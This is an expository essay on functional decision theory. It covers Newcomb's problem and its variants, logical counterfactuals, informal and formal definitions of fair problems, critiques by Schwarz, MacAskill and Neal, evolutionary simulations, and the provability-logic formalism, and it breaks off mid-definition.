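# Functional decision theory: where it is claimed to be optimal, and which information to erase for consistent counterfactuals

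## Predictors, decision theories and options a deterministic agent never takes

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a rule for what an agent with given beliefs and preferences ought to choose. An agent who follows it treats her choice as the output of the mathematical function that her reasoning carries out. She picks the output that would lead to the best outcome, counting its effects wherever that function runs or somebody predicts it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed the rule as a rival to the two standard theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT).

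All three theories tell an agent to take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. To rate an option, the agent has to imagine taking it and decide what else in the world changes along with her choice. In an ordinary case, such as choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill, the answer is usually obvious and the theories agree. They give different answers when something correlates with her choice but is not caused by it. The standard example is a predictor, a process that forecasts the agent's choice and sets her circumstances accordingly.

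### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known case in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already predicted her choice and left. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

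| | Large box full | Large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the large box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Levinstein and Soares (2020) write the three theories in a common notation in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Let a be an action, s a state of the world (here "full" or "empty"), and u(a, s) the utility of doing a in state s, which in this problem is the amount in dollars. P stands for the agent's probabilities, and Σ means the sum over all states s.

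EDT: value of a = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

CDT: value of a = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) · u(a, s)

FDT: value of a = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)

The upright bar in the EDT formula means "given that". The agent treats her own action as evidence of how likely each state is. Given that she one-boxes, the large box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000, a slip that does not affect the choice.) Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

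CDT treats an action as an intervention rather than as news. The intervention is written do(…), a notation from Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation. The agent models the world as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. She sets her action to a, recomputes everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. The contents of the large box are not downstream, because the predictor filled it or left it empty before she chose. The probability p that it is full is therefore the same for both options. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so she two-boxes whatever p is. A competent predictor can follow this reasoning too and leave the large box empty, so she typically gets $1,000.

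FDT keeps the intervention but changes its target. As Levinstein and Soares put it, "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." In the agent's model of the world, the variable FDT(P, G) represents the output of the FDT procedure when it runs on her probabilities P and her graph G. The graph has to show what depends on this output, as well as what causes what. In Newcomb's problem, both her action and the prediction depend on it. Setting the output to "one box" therefore makes the large box 99% likely to be full, while setting it to "two boxes" makes it 1% likely. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000, so she takes one box.

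The argument over Newcomb's problem continues. Causal decision theorists have long replied that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that their wealth is not evidence that they chose rationally. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT and adds that if one-boxers' greater wealth counts against CDT, it counts equally against FDT in the paper's concrete version of the problem. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, redefines EDT and CDT with the equations statisticians use for causal inference, and proposes another rival theory.

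### Dependence without causation

EDT and FDT give the same figures in Newcomb's problem, but FDT relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two processes have this relation when they compute the same function, so their outputs must agree even if neither causes the other.

One thing can depend on another because the other causes it. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, she would have written something different had the display been different. Dependence can also exist without causation. Suppose two calculators at opposite ends of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens, both add 6288 and 1048. Each displays 7336. No signal passes between them and they need not share any history, yet anyone who trusts both machines can infer one result from the other. Coincidence is not enough for dependence. If the Paris calculator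 and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if someone had bought a green one for Paris.

A good predictor is like the second calculator because it has worked out, by whatever means, the result of the agent's reasoning. That link is missing when the prediction doesn't depend on it. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people two-box and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because no conclusion she reaches would change the prediction.

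A blackmail case separates FDT from EDT. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because given the letter, paying implies that there are no termites. An FDT agent refuses, because her decision function affects when the letter comes but not whether there are termites. A disposition to pay would leave her with termites just as often and lose her $1,000 each time the house is sound.

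### The transparent Newcomb problem

Gary Drescher's 2006 variant of Newcomb's problem makes both boxes transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone on seeing it full. If she sees the million, CDT and EDT agree that she should take both boxes, because the money is already there, her choice can't give her evidence that it isn't, and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. FDT still recommends taking only the large box.

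The reason is that a CDT or EDT agent updates on what she sees, ruling out the possibilities in which the large box is empty, while an FDT agent uses what she sees to determine which variable she controls. Her model contains one variable for what her procedure outputs when she sees a full box and another for what it outputs when she sees an empty one. When she sees the million, she intervenes on the first. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she found the large one empty.

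If her procedure's answer to a full box is "one box", then with probability 0.99 the predictor is right, the box is full and she collects $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 it is wrong, the box is empty and she collects $1,000 × q on average. Her expected payoff is $990,000 + $10 × q. If the answer is "two boxes", the predictor is wrong with probability 0.01, and she collects $1,001,000. Otherwise the box is empty and she collects $1,000 × q on average, so her expected payoff is $10,010 + $990 × q. She would take both boxes when the large one is empty, so q is 1, and the expected payoffs are $990,010 for "one box" and $11,000 for "two boxes".

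To make that comparison, an agent who sees a million dollars has to imagine a world in which the money is probably not there. Many philosophers find this perverse. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice because it guarantees $1,000 more, though he grants that nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even CDT and EDT agents, warned in advance, would bind themselves to one-boxing if they could. If binding oneself to an act is rational, they argue, then predictably acting as though one were bound should be rational too. An FDT agent acts this way without binding itself. Both sides agree that one-boxers end up richer. No calculation settles their disagreement, which is about whether to judge the act in the situation where it occurs or the way of deciding that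 led to that situation.

### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

The calculation for the transparent boxes had to mention what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, an event that had not happened. This suggests choosing everything at once. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With two possible observations and two actions there are four policies here:

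| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

An agent who chooses a policy ranks these rows before looking, and then does what the best row prescribes for whatever she sees.

This idea is at the heart of updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of rules that choose the policy that looks best before taking any observation into account. It began with Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai put the reader in the place of a program S that receives an input X, and asked what would follow, logically, from S returning one output rather than another on that input. Every program that calls S would receive that output, and so would every program that calls something logically equivalent to S. Dai's program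 does no explicit updating of probabilities. It did, however, choose its output one input at a time, and Dai later revised this. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for the revised version:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here f is a policy, a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. E is a possible history of the programs the agent cares about, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f, U(E) is the history's utility, and the sum runs over all histories. The agent finds the policy with the highest total, and only then looks up the output that policy assigns to the input it received.

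*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) divides UDT into two ideas, policy selection and the use of logical rather than causal consequences. FDT fully shares the second. Its published formula selects an action for the observation at hand, but a footnote states a preference for a version that selects policies and says the difference matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), neither UDT nor FDT has a formal definition complete enough for an exact comparison, though both seem intended to capture the same notion of dependence.

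They also build theories that have one of the two ideas without the other. To tell these theories apart, they add a third problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two players with identical source code each cooperate or defect. A player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the table, "updateful" theories take the observation as given and "updateless" ones do not.

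| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because the agent's policy is among the causes of the prediction. Updatelessness therefore explains FDT's behaviour in front of the transparent boxes. Logical dependence makes a difference against the twin, because the agent's policy does not cause the twin's policy.

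### Supposing that a function had a different output

Under FDT, the agent compares what would happen if her decision function returned "one box" with what would happen if it returned "two boxes". If she is deterministic, like a computer program, her function has only one output for a given input, and it has that output in the same way that 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. If the output is "one box", there is no possible world in which that function returns "two boxes" on that input. A statement about what would happen if it did is a logical counterfactual. Philosophers use the wider term "counterpossible" for any conditional whose "if" part is impossible.

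Classical logic and conditional probability both fail on such statements. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so from the false supposition that the function returns "two boxes" one can derive both that the agent wins a million and that she wins nothing. Conditional probability fails because an agent who knows herself well enough gives probability zero to the action she will not take, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined.

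Yudkowsky and Soares show that an agent can't avoid the impossible question by asking what would have happened if she had used a different decision function. The predictor studied her actual function, d. If she only imagines running another function, f, the prediction in her imagined world is still about d and no longer matches what she does. To restore the match, she must imagine that everyone who predicts d forecasts as though d behaved like f, which is the supposition she was trying to avoid.

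They defend this by arguing that CDT is no better off, since a deterministic CDT agent also imagines actions she will not perform. This is partly right, but the two cases are not quite alike. A different bodily movement conflicts with the agent's past and the laws of physics, which might have been otherwise, whereas a different output conflicts with mathematics. They add that mathematicians reason comfortably about whether the twin prime conjecture is false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But mathematicians do not know which one is, while an agent who has followed the argument for one-boxing is nearly certain what her function returns and still has to say what would happen if it returned something else.

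The formula takes the graph G as an input, so it cannot be used to decide what the graph should contain. In their examples, Yudkowsky and Soares draw the graph by hand, adding an arrow from the decision function to the prediction because the story mentions a reliable predictor. The $990,000 figure depends on that arrow being correct. They say that nobody yet knows how to construct such a graph in general, or whether Pearl's framework allows it, and they call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Soares and Fallenstein list some of what a method would have to do. It would have to recognise the agent's algorithm in a physical description made of molecules, even if someone had disguised the algorithm or rewritten it in another programming language. It would also have to handle an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, and agents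 who work from a rough model of her. MacDermott and colleagues point out that for a causal graph one could, in principle, run an experiment that assigns actions at random to similar agents and records what follows. They know of no equivalent for logical dependence.

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Chris Leong argued that the agent knows too much. If the predictor is perfect and she sees the million, her knowledge already implies that she one-boxes, so only one choice is consistent with it. If she drops part of that knowledge, a step called erasure, she may have several complete and consistent worlds to compare. Leong tentatively linked the scope of this method to the problems that Yudkowsky and Soares call fair, on which they claim success for FDT, but left open which information to erase and exactly when erasing it works. Anyone who wants to use FDT on a decision problem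 therefore still has to ask whether it is one of the problems on which FDT is claimed to be best, and what the agent must erase to get consistent alternatives.

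## Testing whether a problem lies within the claimed scope

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim for FDT to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They write that FDT appears to be superior to CDT and EDT in all such problems. "Superior" is a little strong, since the three theories agree in simple cases, and a few lines later they write more carefully of a theory that matches or outperforms its rivals. Elsewhere they go further and say that an agent who reasons as FDT prescribes has "the optimal predisposition for whatever fair dilemma she encounters".

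Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory can beat all the others in every setting, because somebody can always design a setting that punishes its followers. A general winner may exist for fair problems, but only if someone can define fairness satisfactorily, and they have no formal definition. Their evidence for FDT is a handful of worked examples and their failure to construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which it loses to a rival. In their conclusion, they say they do not know whether FDT is optimal among decision theories, or even how to define optimality formally. The 2017 claim is therefore best read as a conjecture about a class of problems that is defined only informally.

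Yudkowsky and Soares need to restrict their claim to fair problems because of an old complaint, made by Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978 and David Lewis in 1981, that problems like Newcomb's punish rational agents. Anyone can construct a problem that favours any given theory. For example, "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet, does badly on almost every problem but very well against a predictor who rewards exactly the people who follow it. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's predictor favours one-boxers in the same arbitrary way. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds to the decision and not to how the agent reached it. They argue that agents can control what they choose but not which procedure they run.

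### Applying the two conditions

A problem is within the claimed scope only if the agent knows how it works, including how reliable the predictor is, and her payoffs depend only on her behaviour. The easiest way to check the second condition is to replace her with somebody who makes the same choices for different reasons. If the payoffs change, the problem is out of scope.

Newcomb's problem lies within the claimed scope. The agent knows the predictor's record, and agents who take one box do equally well on average whether they follow EDT, follow FDT or choose on a whim, provided the predictor foresees whims equally well.

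Suppose a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT. An FDT agent could copy an EDT agent's every movement and still get nothing, so this problem is outside the claimed scope. A predictor who rewards followers of alphabetical decision theory is unfair for the same reason. But it is fair to reward people for picking the alphabetically first option, because anyone can pick it.

Suppose instead that the mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. CDT agents get the money and FDT agents don't, but no one's actions in front of the mind reader affect who gets paid. She is rewarding behaviour in a different dilemma, so this problem is out of scope too.

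That verdict depends on how the problems are divided. If the agent knows that she will face both Newcomb's problem and an infallible mind reader of this kind, she can treat them as a single problem. Taking both boxes then earns her an average of $11,000 from the boxes plus $1,000,000 from the mind reader, or $1,011,000 in total, compared with $990,000 for taking one box. The combined problem is fair, and an FDT agent facing it takes both boxes.

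The condition that the agent's beliefs be accurate also excludes the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares list among FDT's victories over EDT. In this imaginary case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent who follows EDT doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so she gives up a pleasure for nothing. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, if everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. For her belief in the correlation to be accurate, she would have to live among people who decide differently from her, without knowing that they do. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. The case for FDT over EDT then has to rest on other problems, such as the termite letter.

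### A copy of the agent, and programs on a clock

Even with both conditions, a problem that FDT loses passes the informal test. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses because the copy returns whatever her function returns. A CDT or EDT agent might win.

This game passes the swap check because if the copy picks A, everyone who picks A suffers, whatever their reasons. Yet the game is plainly rigged against FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say the right comparison is between an FDT agent who has to differ from an FDT copy and a CDT agent who has to differ from a CDT copy. They do not know how to translate problems this way in general, or whether every problem has such a counterpart. Without a general rule, a defender of FDT can call a counterexample unfair, and nobody can check whether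 it is. The formal version of fairness, in which any two agents who act alike get the same outcome, makes the question precise enough for proofs.

The copy suggests that the test is too loose, but Chris Leong argues in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that it is also too strict. He imagines programs that output either A or B and count as short or long depending on how long they run. Each combination of output and length has its own reward. Two programs that output A can therefore receive different rewards, so the problem fails the test if only outputs count as behaviour.

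Still, a single program can do well here whatever the four rewards are. It calculates all four, then answers at once if the largest goes to a short program and waits if it goes to a long one. As long as the calculation fits within the short limit, the program always wins, and Leong is willing to call the problem fair in a limited sense. A reward for following EDT is different because a program can choose how long to run after it has looked at the rewards, but it can't choose which theory it was using when it looked.

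Leong extends the idea in two ways. If the calculation is too slow for the short limit, a program can still win whenever the largest reward happens to go to a long one. Fairness can also be a matter of degree, depending on how much spare time a program has before it must commit to the short option. A program that must handle many kinds of problem, or that double-checks its sums and philosophical assumptions, needs more time and may miss a reward that a cruder program would collect.

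The example fits the original definition if running time counts as part of the agent's behaviour. But the formula an FDT agent uses to choose an output has no term for how long the choice takes. The agent would need some way to represent its own running time before the optimality claim could extend to Leong's wider class.

### Predictors that do not model the agent

Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor makes its prediction. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that most ways of predicting someone's choice do not involve running her algorithm or anything like it. If Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two, the predictor might only ask where she comes from. Or it might paint the small box her favourite colour, expecting her to take it. On the most natural reading, FDT recommends taking both boxes in these cases, as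 it does when the predictor looks only at eye colour. MacAskill considers this a serious fault, because the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory and never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

The swap check gives a reason for treating these cases differently. If the predictor looks only at nationality, a Scot and an Englishwoman who both take one box leave with different sums because of where they were born, so the problem is unfair and FDT's record on it doesn't count. Excluding such problems protects the optimality claim but narrows it. Many predictors fall between these cases. If some Scots take one box because of a story they all heard as children, a Scot who reasons from the same story has something in common with them, though probably not enough to change the prediction. The informal test doesn't specify how much shared reasoning is enough.

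The theories can disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Let R be the probability that the prediction is correct, whichever choice the agent makes. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is worth more when R exceeds 50.05%.

The statistician Radford Neal uses this fact in *When to take one box, when to take two*, published in August 2026. He describes versions of the problem that somebody could stage. The predictor examines each participant, perhaps by measuring her height or looking up her school grades, and uses ordinary statistical patterns to guess what she will do. She gets a room, pencil and paper, and as much time as she likes to think only after the predictor has filled the boxes. Neal argues that once people picture these details, it is clear that she should take both boxes.

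He argues that near-perfect prediction would instead require simulating the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulated participant would be conscious and have experiences just like the real one's. A participant deciding how many boxes to take could not tell whether she was real or simulated. If she is simulated, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. CDT then recommends taking one box, at least if the simulated participant cares what the real one receives.

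Neal presents this as a vindication of CDT, which he thinks gives the right answer in every version. It is less damaging to FDT than it looks, because if MacAskill's reading is correct, FDT also recommends taking both boxes against a statistical predictor and one box against a simulator. The two theories would then differ more in their reasons than in their choices in Newcomb's problem.

Neal's recommendations still differ from FDT's in other cases. Neal holds that, on the usual assumptions, people should defect in a prisoner's dilemma and stay home in a large election. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which voting costs each of ten people $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. CDT agents who know how the others reason stay home unless they already expect the others to vote. FDT agents vote because each expects the others to reach the same conclusion.

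### Mechanical blackmail

A blackmail problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein lies more clearly within the claimed scope, but FDT's answer to it is harder to accept. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. Since she doesn't want to incriminate herself for nothing, she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent then receives a letter explaining all this.

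CDT and EDT agents both pay, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so both kinds of agent are attractive targets.

An FDT agent counts the effect of her answer on whether the letter comes at all. Let e be the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a person who would refuse to pay up. Then:

Expected cost of being someone who pays = $1,000

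Expected cost of being someone who refuses = e × $1,000,000

The two costs are equal when e is 0.1%. Below that an FDT agent refuses, and above it she pays.

| Chance of a wrong prediction | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing | FDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $1,000 | $110 | refuse |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | either |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | pay |

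Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.0009 (0.09%) as their example of when to refuse. They print 0.011% as their example of when to pay, but refusing costs only $110 at that rate, so this appears to be a typo for 0.11%.

The problem is fair by the informal standard, because the outcome depends only on what the agent does with the letter and on what the blackmailer expects her to do. But FDT's advantage depends heavily on the condition on beliefs. Suppose the agent thinks the blackmailer errs 0.05% of the time, but the true rate is 0.5%. She refuses to pay, expecting this to cost her $500 on average, but it actually costs her $5,000 on average, five times as much as paying. To benefit from FDT here, she must be able to tell these two error rates apart, and it is hard to see how the victim of a single blackmail attempt would learn to do that.

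### Which agents to compare

Suppose 10,000 people would refuse and 10,000 would pay, with an error rate of 0.09%. All of the payers receive letters and lose $10 million in total. Nine of the refusers receive letters and lose $9 million in total. The refusers lose less as a group, but each of the nine could have saved $999,000 by paying after she received the letter.

Both comparisons are correct, but Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares use the first without justifying it. Among people who already face a choice between paying and refusing, those who follow CDT do far better, and the same is true among people who see two full boxes. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent ends up in each situation.

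Schwarz makes the point with smaller stakes. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, and you know that nothing similar will ever happen to you again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. You probably wouldn't be in this position if you were the kind of person who refuses, but he considers that irrelevant because you can no longer choose to avoid being blackmailed. He admits that he cannot prove this from premises his opponents would accept.

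Schwarz also grants that the wider comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime, and that purely selfish agents might do better with FDT in a world like ours. But the engineer could instead change what the agent wants. A CDT agent with a strong sense of pride, who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit, refuses to pay and attracts few blackmailers. One who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own cooperates with the twin. A theory about preferences can therefore explain why refusing blackmail can be beneficial, without a new theory of choice. It does not cover Newcomb's problem, where Schwarz's proud and caring agent would still take both boxes, but he replies that such cases practically never arise.

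Schwarz thinks the same disagreement affects what counts as "fair". In a fair problem, the outcome is supposed to depend only on the agent's behaviour. A defender of EDT will take "depend" to mean that the behaviour is evidence of the outcome, and by that standard EDT often beats FDT. A defender of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the large box, which the agent cannot affect. In Schwarz's view, FDT comes out ahead only on a reading made to suit it.

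The swap check avoids part of this objection, because one can observe that people who act alike receive the same outcome without settling what depends on what. But the check only determines which problems are admissible. Judging who wins an admissible problem still requires choosing whether to compare whole groups or people who hold the same letter.

Schwarz describes a case in which he thinks FDT does worse than CDT on any measure. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing, even miserably. FDT therefore recommends having a child, whereas a CDT agent in his place would stay childless and happy.

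The comparison behind this apparent defeat is open to the same doubt as the game with the copy, because the CDT agent benefits from having a father who followed FDT. If each son had a father who followed the same theory as he does, the CDT fathers would mostly have stayed childless, and few of their sons would exist to have the advantage. The informal notion of fairness does not settle whether that is the right comparison.

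A later critique on the forum LessWrong, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, argues that decision theories tell people which decisions are wise, and that questions about which dispositions are good to have, or how to program an AI, belong to another subject. One commenter replied that this wins the argument by definition. The reply has some force because Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a decision can be wise if people who predictably make it end up poorer. But Yudkowsky and Soares can't win by definition either, and it is unclear whether their phrase "utility achieved" applies to single acts or to ways of deciding. MacAskill makes this complaint in detail. A moral theory can judge acts, characters or rules, and an act that follows the best rule need not be the best act. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between judging several of these things without saying so.

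### The bomb

MacAskill also gives the most uncomfortable example. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you. Her rule was to put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and to keep Left empty otherwise. She left a note telling you that she predicted Right. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life ahead of you, and nobody will ever predict you again.

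Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take Left, because if your decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb.

This verdict depends on what the simulated person saw, which the original story leaves open. If she saw no bomb, the prediction was about a different input, and your response to a visible bomb has no effect on it. An FDT agent could then take Right without any loss. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a later version of the case which specifies that the predictor forecasts what you will do on seeing the bomb. FDT still recommends Left in that version.

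MacAskill says that this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he thinks any plausible theory should respect. The principle is that when you are certain what state the world is in and what each option would bring you, you should take the option that brings you the most. Here you can see the bomb and you know what it does, so you are certain of both.

Defenders of FDT can't call the problem unfair, because the outcome depends only on what you do and what the predictor expected, and you know exactly how reliable she was. Instead, they judge your policy by the probabilities that held before you looked into the box, as they do with the transparent boxes. A person who would take Left whatever she saw dies with a probability of one in a trillion trillion, and otherwise keeps her $100. A person who would take Right on seeing a bomb almost always sees one and pays $100. If you could put a money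 value on your life, taking Left would be the better policy as long as that value was below $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶. On this view, someone who faces the bomb and regrets her policy took a bet at excellent odds and lost.

The comparison with gambling is weaker than it first appears, because a gambler who has lost has no decision left to make, while the person in front of the boxes can still take Right and live. Defenders can answer that if she were going to take Right, she would never have had such good odds. That is true, but it concerns her chances beforehand, and MacAskill asks what she should do now.

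The case does show that FDT's success on fair problems, if real, is success on average over everything that might have happened. It doesn't guarantee a good result for someone facing a particular choice, even when she is certain of the consequences.

### Letting the theories compete

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, hoped to move beyond arguments of this sort by running experiments. His simulations start with agents of different types, who play a game many times in each generation. The program then copies 1% of the agents, with a bias towards the highest earners, and removes 1%, with a bias towards the lowest earners. It also gives a random type to 0.1% of them so that no type disappears permanently.

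One of the games is the transparent Newcomb problem. If p is the predictor's accuracy, H the amount that may be in the large box and L the amount in the small one, taking one box is the better policy when

p > H / (2H − L)

Topper began with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. With H at 10,000, L at 1,000 and an accuracy of 99%, far above the required 53% or so, the FDT agents quickly took over. They took over within 200 generations even when every agent started with CDT. He then drew the accuracy and both amounts at random, and FDT quickly came to dominate in three of six runs. When taking both boxes is better according to the formula, FDT agents take both and earn the same as CDT agents.

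For the prisoner's dilemma, he used equal numbers of FDT agents, agents who always cooperate, and agents who always defect (as CDT recommends). Mutual cooperation gave each player 7 and mutual defection gave each 4, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got 1. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents worked out that they should cooperate only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation they could expect 6.8 per game, against 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and they came to dominate the population. They needed a signal that was about 65% accurate to do this. At 60% or below, they always defected and spread no faster than the defectors.

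This second game fails the fairness test, at least if one applies it strictly. The signal indicates the opponent's type, not what she is about to do. Somebody who behaved exactly like an FDT agent but gave off a cooperator's signal would usually face defection. The FDT agents benefit partly from recognising each other, which is close to a reward for following a named theory. The transparent boxes problem is better evidence because its predictor forecasts the action itself.

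Topper's third game is a contest in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two thirds of the average. A third of the agents guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. In the first round the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right. But Topper built his CDT agents to leave the other CDT agents out of their forecast, and he concedes that this makes their behaviour "perhaps rather shallow". A causal decision theorist could estimate what similar people will guess without supposing that her own guess affects theirs, so the result reflects this way of programming CDT more than the theory itself.

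The experiments support the claim, which Schwarz had largely granted, that selfish agents who follow FDT often earn more on average. Topper included none of the proud or caring CDT agents that Schwarz would build instead, so the simulations do not show that FDT is the best way to get those earnings. They also cannot settle what to do about the bomb, because they select agents by their total earnings over all encounters, and Schwarz and MacAskill dispute that standard of success. This kind of selection also gives almost no weight to rare disasters. The first transparent-box run involved about 30 million encounters, while an FDT agent would expect to burn only once in about a trillion trillion encounters with MacAskill's boxes.

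## What has been proved about optimality

The theorems that come closest to Yudkowsky and Soares's conjecture about FDT concern a simplified version of UDT. Researchers in and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, proved most of them from 2014 onwards. They wrote agents and decision problems as logical formulas, which let them define fairness exactly. In this setting, for each fair problem, some version of UDT gets the best available outcome, but no single theory is best on all fair problems.

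### Agents and universes as formulas

A decision problem here is a computer program, the "universe", with a gap for the agent's program. The universe runs the agent and computes the payoff from the agent's action. In Newcomb's problem, it runs the agent once to make the prediction and puts a million dollars in the large box if the output is "one box". It then runs the agent again to determine the agent's actual choice. Both runs give the same output, so the prediction is always correct and only one-boxers get the million.

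The agent has the universe's source code as well as its own. It can't find out what an action would earn by running the universe, because the universe would run the agent, which would run the universe, and so on forever. So it looks for proofs about the universe in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe what programs do.

Logicians write □X for "PA proves X" and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ means that PA proves no contradiction, i.e. that it is consistent. Almost all mathematicians believe this, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove it if PA is consistent. So a statement can be true without being provable in PA, and most of the results below depend on this fact.

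The rules for reasoning with the box make up Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL. *A primer on provability logic* explains that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form. We can therefore argue informally about what PA proves and carry the conclusion over to GL.

The agent's action depends on what PA proves about the universe, and the universe's outcome depends on the agent's action. Circular definitions like this can have no solution. For example, no sentence X is true exactly when X is false. But if the agent refers to the universe only inside boxes, meaning only in statements about what PA proves, the fixed point theorem guarantees that the definition has a solution. Any two solutions are provably equivalent, so every agent of this kind has a definite action in every universe of this kind. *Provability Logic* credits the theorem to independent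 proofs by D. de Jongh and G. Sambin in 1975.

Suppose an agent takes one box if PA proves that taking one box yields the million, and takes both otherwise. Let A mean "the agent takes one box" and M mean "it gets the million". The two programs become two formulas:

A ↔ □(A → M)

M ↔ A

PA proves from the universe's code that M holds whenever A does. So the proof the agent is looking for exists, and the agent takes one box and gets the million.

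### The formal definition of a fair problem

Let a stand for a list of statements, "the agent takes action 1", "the agent takes action 2" and so on, exactly one of which is true. A decision problem P turns this list into another list, P(a), which states which outcome occurs. The problem is extensional if, for any two agents a and b,

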